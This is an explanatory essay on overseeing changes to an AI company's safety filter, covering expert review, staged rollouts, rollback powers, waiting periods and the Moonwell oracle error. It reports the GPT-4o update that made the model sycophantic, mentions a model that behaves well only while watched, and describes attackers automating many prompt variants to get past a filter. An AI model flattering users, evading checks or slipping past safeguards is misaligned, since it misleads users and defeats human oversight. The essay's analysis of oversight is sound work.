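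The filter's three reviewers should write down their estimates separately, discuss them, and then submit final verdicts at the same time. The company should publish all three, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. A reviewer who objects should also be able to speak to the directors without the engineer or the chief executive editing her report.

### How far AI safety experts agree

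Expert review is most useful when qualified people tend to reach the same answer for good reasons. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured agreement among ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. They scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs.

Baig and colleagues found that, before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% when they counted only judgements made with strong confidence. They then kept 92 comparisons in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and estimated that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. In the 50 comparisons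 where someone else had also scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Researchers who agree only 53% of the time may still be doing better than guessing. If one proposal is better and two people each independently recognise it with probability *p*, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 53% then corresponds to a reliability (*p*) of about 0.62, 68% to 0.80, and 77% to about 0.87. The invented directors, with a reliability of 0.6, would agree only 52% of the time. These conversions fail if the researchers share biases, because people who make the same mistakes agree more often without being right more often.

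The study therefore doesn't show that an expert would judge the filter correctly 77% of the time. The researchers were predicting which ideas would make good research, and nobody yet knows which would have. Baig and colleagues gave them 90 minutes to read about 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes each, which a commenter on *TASTE* thought was too little to form a careful opinion. Reviewers with 20 hours and a working copy of the filter can replace many opinions with measurements. However, Baig and colleagues chose the 92 comparisons because one proposal seemed clearly better, and a company can't limit itself to clear cases.

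Experts reviewing safeguards probably disagree for the same reasons as the researchers whose disagreements Baig and colleagues analysed. In 17% of those disagreements, somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9% somebody didn't know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix both. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about results, such as how widely a technique would work, and a test might settle that. In another 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and practicality differently. When reviewers of a filter disagree about how much each harm matters, they should pass the question back to the board.

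### Capture, shared blind spots and scarce reviewers

Overseers are captured when they come to serve the people they are supposed to check. Rules about individual members' interests do little to prevent this if whoever appoints the members wants a particular result. In July 2026 the FDA asked a committee whether specialist pharmacies should be able to make seven peptides. These are short chains of amino acids that people inject in the hope of healing injuries or looking younger. Earlier committees, made up mostly of university experts, had rejected a series of such ingredients. The new committee included more than half a dozen people who ran clinics, online businesses or pharmacies specialising in peptides, according to ABC News' *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026).

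The FDA's own staff advised against the first peptide, BPC-157. The only trial they could find of it as a treatment for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, had 46 participants, who received it as an enema, not an injection. The committee still backed it 8 to 6, with one abstention. *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides* (Semuels, 2026) reported that the yes votes came largely from members who represented or advised telehealth companies, which stood to benefit. Over two days the committee supported six of the seven peptides, according to ABC News' *FDA advisers narrowly vote to add 6 peptides to a drug compounding list* (2026), but the FDA still has to decide.

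Many who voted yes argued that patients would otherwise buy peptides from illegal or unregulated sellers. They may be right, but their claim is about how buyers behave, not whether the drug works, and they had money at stake. A company could create a similar conflict of interest by replacing its filter reviewers with people who sell chatbot services to schools. Fixed terms would make this harder, and so would having reviewers nominated by a body that neither wants the change nor pays for the review.

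Even honest reviewers can all miss the same faults. If three reviewers each miss 20% of faults independently, fewer than 1% of faults will escape all three. But if 10% of faults are of a kind none of them would think to look for, at least 10% will escape however many similar reviewers the company adds. The ten researchers in the TASTE study all came from one research centre and one fellowship programme, and AI companies may well recruit reviewers from equally small circles. It is better to choose reviewers with different backgrounds and methods. One could try to break the filter, another could study real conversations, and a third could check what happens when the filter fails.

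Few people are likely to understand both chemical weapons and AI filters, and many of those who do may work for AI companies. The board can ease this shortage by dividing the work. Portuguese speakers can write the test questions, a chemist can judge how dangerous the answers are without knowing how the filter works, and a statistician can check the estimates. Any expert with ties to AI companies should ideally have ties to several, since the FDA members with ties to both sides showed no clear bias.

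AI models can't yet replace expert judgement here, though they could help write test questions. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' choices 60% of the time. A model's stated probability that one proposal was better than another could shift by up to 25 percentage points when their order was swapped.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Two proposals from late 2026 would bring in reviewers even if the company didn't invite them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a law requiring the leading AI companies to assess their risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside them. The government could also block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

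The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, reports that the act would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm other people. The government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

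An evaluator inside the company could see a filter while engineers are still designing it, when it is easier to change. She could also hear about failed tests that never reach a report. But she would depend on the same staff for explanations every day, and might hope to work for the company later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faces a similar problem with the inspectors it stations at power plants, so it limits how long they can stay at one plant. A government could rotate AI evaluators in the same way, pay them from public funds, and make them wait before taking a job at a company they have inspected.

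David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge usually means that large companies support rules they can afford and smaller rivals can't. There is some reason to worry, since Anthropic would gain if testing costs kept competitors away. But Amodei's proposal is aimed at the leading companies, including his own, and would let the government stop training that Anthropic might want to do. Legislators could reduce the risk further by exempting small developers whose models fall below a set capability level, and by barring regulated companies from choosing the evaluators or writing the tests.

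## Releasing the change in stages and keeping a way back

Even after a vote and an expert review, the new filter may contain a fault that nobody noticed. If the company releases it to a small share of users first, the fault will affect fewer people, and the engineers may find it before everyone has the new version.

### Planning the stages

For the invented filter, the directors could approve a plan like this one:

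1. The company gives the new filter to 1% of its users, chosen at random, including speakers of all ten main languages. Volunteers would be a worse choice, because people who like trying new features may ask different questions.
2. For 30 days, staff count the harmless questions that the filter still refuses and any dangerous answers that the old filter would have prevented. They can check the second by running the old filter on the same question.
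3. The company restores the old filter for everyone after one such dangerous answer.
4. A named employee can stop the trial at any time without asking permission. This shouldn't be the engineer, who wants the change to succeed.
5. If nothing triggers the stopping rule, 10% of users get the new filter for another 30 days, and then everyone does.
6. The engineers keep the old filter ready to run, and practise switching back to it before the trial starts.

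The board should fix these rules in advance, because somebody who checks the results every day can wait for a good day and declare success. In 1969 Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated that if researchers use a test with a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there, but check the results ten times as the data come in and stop at the first positive one, the chance rises to about 19%.

Before the first stage, the company can also do a shadow run, in which both filters score real questions for a week but only the old one blocks any. This shows which questions the new filter would let through, without giving anyone a dangerous answer. It can't show how people would behave once the new filter was in use.

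### Voting for a trial instead of a prediction

The full relaxation would avoid 20,000 refusals a month. A director who thinks one dangerous answer is as bad as 9,000 refusals should want it only if it adds fewer than about 2.2 dangerous answers a month. The engineer's estimate is 0.5 to 8, which could fall on either side of that limit. With a staged release, the director doesn't have to predict the number and only has to decide whether the trial is worth its risk.

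If the true figure is 8 a month, the first stage would add 0.08 dangerous answers on average and the second 0.8, or 0.88 in total. Releasing the filter to everyone for the same two months would add 16. If staff notice every dangerous answer, the stopping rule would end the trial 59% of the time when the true figure is 8 and 5% of the time when it is 0.5.

A trial can make up for some of a vote's weaknesses. Suppose it stops 80% of harmful changes and wrongly stops 10% of sound ones. If nine independent directors, each judging correctly 60% of the time, decide by simple majority, about 5% of harmful changes and 66% of sound ones then reach all users. Requiring six votes without a trial is worse on both counts, since 9.9% of harmful changes and 48% of sound ones reach all users. If the directors copy the engineer half the time, the trial cuts the share of harmful changes that reach all users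 from 37% to about 7%.

But directors may vote less carefully if they know a trial will follow. If they approve everything, 20% of harmful changes will reach all users.

There is also an ethical objection to a live trial, which could harm people who never agreed to it, such as someone a user poisons. A small first group limits how many people receive dangerous answers, but those people could still hurt others outside the group. The company therefore shouldn't use a live trial to find out whether the filter lets through complete recipes for nerve agents. Specialists can test that on a secure computer.

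### What a trial without failures rules out

If each session fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* sessions without a failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Sessions without a failure | Failure rates ruled out | Time needed at 10,000 sessions a day |
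|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | About 7 hours |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | 3 days |
| 300,000 | Above 1 in 100,000 | 30 days |
| 3,000,000 | Above 1 in 1,000,000 | 300 days |

Suppose the company has a million sessions a day, and 1% of users produce 10,000 of them. A month without failures in that group would rule out rates above 1 in 100,000. Across all users, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would still mean 300 dangerous answers a month, and the engineer's most pessimistic estimate was 8. So the first stage can reveal a very bad mistake, but it can't confirm that the estimate is right.

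Most sessions provide little evidence about safety because the user isn't asking anything dangerous. If all users together ask 1,000 dangerous questions a month, the first group will ask about ten. Even if the filter blocks all ten, it could be missing as many as a quarter of such questions. The engineer's 300 test questions are much better evidence of how often the filter misses them, though only for English.

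The 3/*n* rule also works only if staff notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. And if 300 people account for all 3,000 sessions and each keeps asking much the same thing, the company may learn little more from the trial than it would from 300 sessions.

#### Delayed and deliberate harm

Some harms appear only after the trial has ended. A user might learn something dangerous in the first week and act on it a year later, or come to depend on a chatbot's advice over many months. The company can reduce the second kind of harm by continuing to follow the first group after it widens the release, because a problem that takes three months of use to develop will probably appear in that group first.

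Attackers are harder to plan for because they don't behave like a random sample of users. An attacker can wait until everyone has the new filter, and can use software to try thousands of versions of the same question. If each version independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100,000 attempts will succeed. The attacker can then share the wording that worked. A month of ordinary homework questions won't reveal this weakness, so the company also needs to pay people to attack the filter.

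### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, on a small group of users and still released a faulty model to everyone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened.

OpenAI trains such a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of a user and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

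Sycophancy means trying to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. The new model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The company then ran an A/B test, giving some users the new model to compare it with the old one, and those users seemed to like it. But some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. They didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it.

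OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a model with good results because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to launch. The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

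#### Why the ratings didn't reveal the problem

The ratings worked like a very large vote on how the model should behave. Each one recorded whether a user liked an answer, not whether the answer was good for them. If 55% of people prefer a flattering answer to a better one, a majority of 101 raters will choose the flattering answer about 84% of the time. Adding more raters makes the wrong result more likely, as it does in any group whose members are usually wrong.

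OpenAI also used ratings to judge its A/B tests, along with users' choices between pairs of answers and their patterns of use. Training had already pushed the model towards answers that people rate highly, so high ratings in the tests were weak evidence that the answers were good. A slower release would have exposed fewer people to the faulty model, but it might not have revealed the fault any sooner if staff had kept relying on the same measures.

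In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) says he thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the expert testers. The testers did notice something that the tests didn't detect. But a company would release very little if it cancelled every update that felt slightly off to someone. When a tester has a doubt they can't explain, the company could instead delay the release for a week while staff write a test for the possible cause.

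OpenAI also promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model earlier. The company hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates in future and list their known limitations.

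The hypothetical board should likewise test changes together. If the directors approve a looser filter in March and less monitoring of conversations in April, separate trials won't show what happens when both are in force.

### Moonwell's missing multiplication

ChatGPT's users had the old model back about five days after the faulty release began. Moonwell, a lending system that runs on several blockchains, also took about five days to correct one price.

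Borrowers on the lending system Moonwell put up cryptocurrency as collateral for their loans. If the collateral becomes worth too little, anyone can repay part of the loan and take some of the collateral at a discount, which is called liquidation. The system gets its prices from programs called oracles. In February 2026, Moonwell's token holders voted on a routine-looking proposal to start using new oracle contracts, which would also bring in extra revenue. It passed with 99.1% in favour, according to Rekt's *Moonwell*.

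One of the affected tokens, cbETH, represents ether that its owner has locked up to earn rewards. A cbETH token was worth about 1.12 ether, so its price in dollars was 1.12 times the price of ether. The new setting left out this multiplication, so when the change took effect on 15 February, Moonwell priced the token at $1.12 instead of about $2,200.

Automated trading programs began liquidating loans almost immediately, because repaying about a dollar of debt now bought a token worth $2,200. A few people also put up very little collateral and borrowed cbETH at the false price. Within four minutes, the firm that managed Moonwell's risk noticed the error and cut the borrowing limit almost to zero. This prevented new loans but not further liquidations. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reported that correcting the price required a vote and a timelock, which together took five days and which nobody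 could bypass.

Restoring the right price didn't give anyone their money back. Borrowers lost 1,096 cbETH, and Moonwell was owed about $1.78 million in loans that no longer had enough collateral. Its recovery plan counted about 181 borrowers with net losses of $2.68 million, according to The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026). The plan offered about $310,000 at once and the rest from future revenue over up to 12 months. Six months after the error, users were still arguing over who should pay, according to The Defiant's *Moonwell Loses $8.7 Million To MAMO Price Manipulation On Base*.

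#### Whether AI caused the error

The code for the change listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), a machine-written summary in an incident database, therefore attributes the loss to faulty code that Claude helped write. The evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests. Rekt also blames the AI, but lists Claude's specific contributions as small repairs and checks, none of which was the missing multiplication. Those contributions still show that Claude worked on the code without flagging the error. A second AI tool, GitHub's Copilot, reviewed all four changed files and missed it too, as did the human reviewers.

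Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the security auditor who first blamed Claude later said even senior developers could have made the same mistake, and criticised the testing instead. Claude's contributions included a check that each price was greater than zero, which a price of $1.12 passes. A test that failed whenever a new price differed from the old one by more than 5% would have caught the error before the vote.

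The proposer could have run the new oracles alongside the old ones for a week and given token holders a table of both sets of prices. Voters didn't need to read code to ask for this comparison or check it, since anyone can look up what cbETH sells for.

### Timelocks and emergency powers

A timelock gives people time to inspect the exact version of a change that will take effect, and to withdraw their money if they don't like it. But it helps only if somebody uses that time. Nobody noticed the wrong price during Moonwell's voting period and timelock, and the same delay then held up the repair. Compound's seven-day process for making changes also delayed its repair in 2021.

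Some lending systems apply the delay only to changes that add risk. Under Morpho's *Roles & Capabilities*, a manager can lower the limit on a market immediately but must wait out a timelock before raising it. Multipli's *Governance and Emergency Controls* lets a guardian pause risky actions immediately, while anything that loosens the rules must wait at least 24 hours. OpenZeppelin's widely used voting software can also let a guardian cancel a proposal at any stage, which is useful if somebody finds a fault during the timelock.

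Moonwell had emergency powers too. In May 2024 its token holders approved a five-member Security Council that could pause borrowing, transfers and liquidations, but resuming them required a vote, according to Moonwell's published proposal. If the council still had this power in February 2026, it could have stopped the later liquidations, but a pause would also have stopped liquidations of loans that really had gone bad.

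Pausing can hurt innocent users and still come too late to prevent a loss. In August 2026 an attacker manipulated the price of another token on Moonwell and took about $8.7 million. Moonwell responded by cutting borrowing limits almost to zero in every main market on Base, the blockchain where it did most of its business. According to The Defiant, it announced the cuts about two hours after the attacker started borrowing. The attacker already had the money, and customers who had done nothing wrong could no longer borrow.

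Very broad emergency powers create a different danger, because anyone who took over the role that holds them could do enormous damage. Moonwell's *Break Glass Guardian* proposal gave three community members the power to declare an emergency and move control of any part of the system to an address chosen in advance. In a 2022 audit, the security firm Halborn found that the role had too much power, and it listed the problem as solved that August. It also found that the code set the timelock's delay to zero.

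#### A power only to restore the old safeguard

The invented company needs a power that works in minutes but that nobody can use to take control. The board could therefore let named people restore the version of the filter that was in force before the latest change, and do nothing else. It could set these conditions:

- Any one of three people can use the power: the employee in charge of the trial, the record-keeper or an outside reviewer.
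- It applies only to changes that loosened the filter. Undoing a tightening could reopen a weakness that engineers had just closed.
- Whoever uses it tells all the directors the reason within 24 hours.
- The directors vote within 14 days on whether to bring the new filter back. Until they do, the old one stays.
- The power ends 90 days after the full release, because by then the old filter may no longer work well with the rest of the system.

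Requiring two or three people to agree would make misuse harder but could cause delay. If each person has an 80% chance of being available within ten minutes, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the three is available, a 90% chance that at least two are, and a 51% chance that all three are. One person is enough because the worst they can do is bring back a filter that the company was using recently. Students would then face more refusals for up to two weeks, which matters but is much less harmful than a filter that lets through instructions for making a poison.

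With a similar power, somebody at Moonwell could have restored the old price source within minutes. Borrowers would still have lost whatever the trading programs took before then.

### Changes that nobody can undo

If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), people can copy them, and the company can't get those copies back. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computer without the company's filters, or retrain it to answer questions it used to refuse.

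A staged release works poorly for model weights because the first public stage, publishing them, is irreversible. A company can first offer the model through its own servers and then give the weights to a few researchers under contract. But the company's filters are in place during a trial on its servers, so the company learns little from it about what people could do without them. Before publishing the weights, the company should turn the filters off and pay specialists to undo the model's safety training. The directors should also ask whether equally capable weights are already public, because publishing another set would then add less danger.

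The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that the chance to learn more can justify delaying an irreversible action even if acting now looks worthwhile. Suppose that publishing the weights gains 10 points if it turns out to be safe, loses 50 if it doesn't, and has a 10% chance of being unsafe. Publishing now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average. Suppose also that waiting six months reduces the benefit from 10 points to 9.

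| What the company learns by waiting | Average value of waiting |
|---|---|
| It finds out for certain whether publishing is safe | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| It discovers half of the unsafe cases | 0.9 × 9 − 0.05 × 50 = 5.6 |
| Nothing | 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 50 = 3.1 |

Waiting is better than publishing now in the first two cases but worse in the third. So if the directors vote to wait, they should also decide who will test the model in the meantime and what result would stop them from publishing.

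### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Companies can also, without publishing anything, make changes that are hard to undo. If a new model helps build its successor, some of its faults may end up in the successor, and going back to the older model won't remove them. Amodei's proposed law includes a wait, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, meant to keep AI systems from building ever more capable successors without human intervention or understanding. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

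Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the difference as a sign of the competitive pressure on AI companies. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it later. It has also postponed the first phase of training its next model from November to January. Amodei said that delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, though the number alone doesn't show how serious they were.

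Critics think these waits are too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of models would be enough to put AI beyond human control. He calculates that six waits of 14 days would delay that loss of control by 84 days. He thinks a company that might be about to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

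Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more positive about waiting periods. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. These are middle estimates from a model with wide uncertainty, and they assume the wait applies to every small improvement. He recommends a longer period and would prefer to pause AI research altogether while governments negotiate a slowdown.

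Lifland also estimates that Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that makes little difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

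A longer wait also gives the company time to gather more evidence. If staff check 10,000 of the model's tasks a day and find no failures, they could rule out failure rates above about 1 in 47,000 after 14 days and above 1 in 300,000 after 90 days. This again assumes that failures occur at random. A model that behaves well only while people are checking it could pass either test.

A fixed waiting period also ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. Anthropic says it will extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The law could likewise require a minimum wait and tests that the model must pass before it helps build the next one. Someone other than the company should judge the results, because the company loses ground to its competitors with every extra week.
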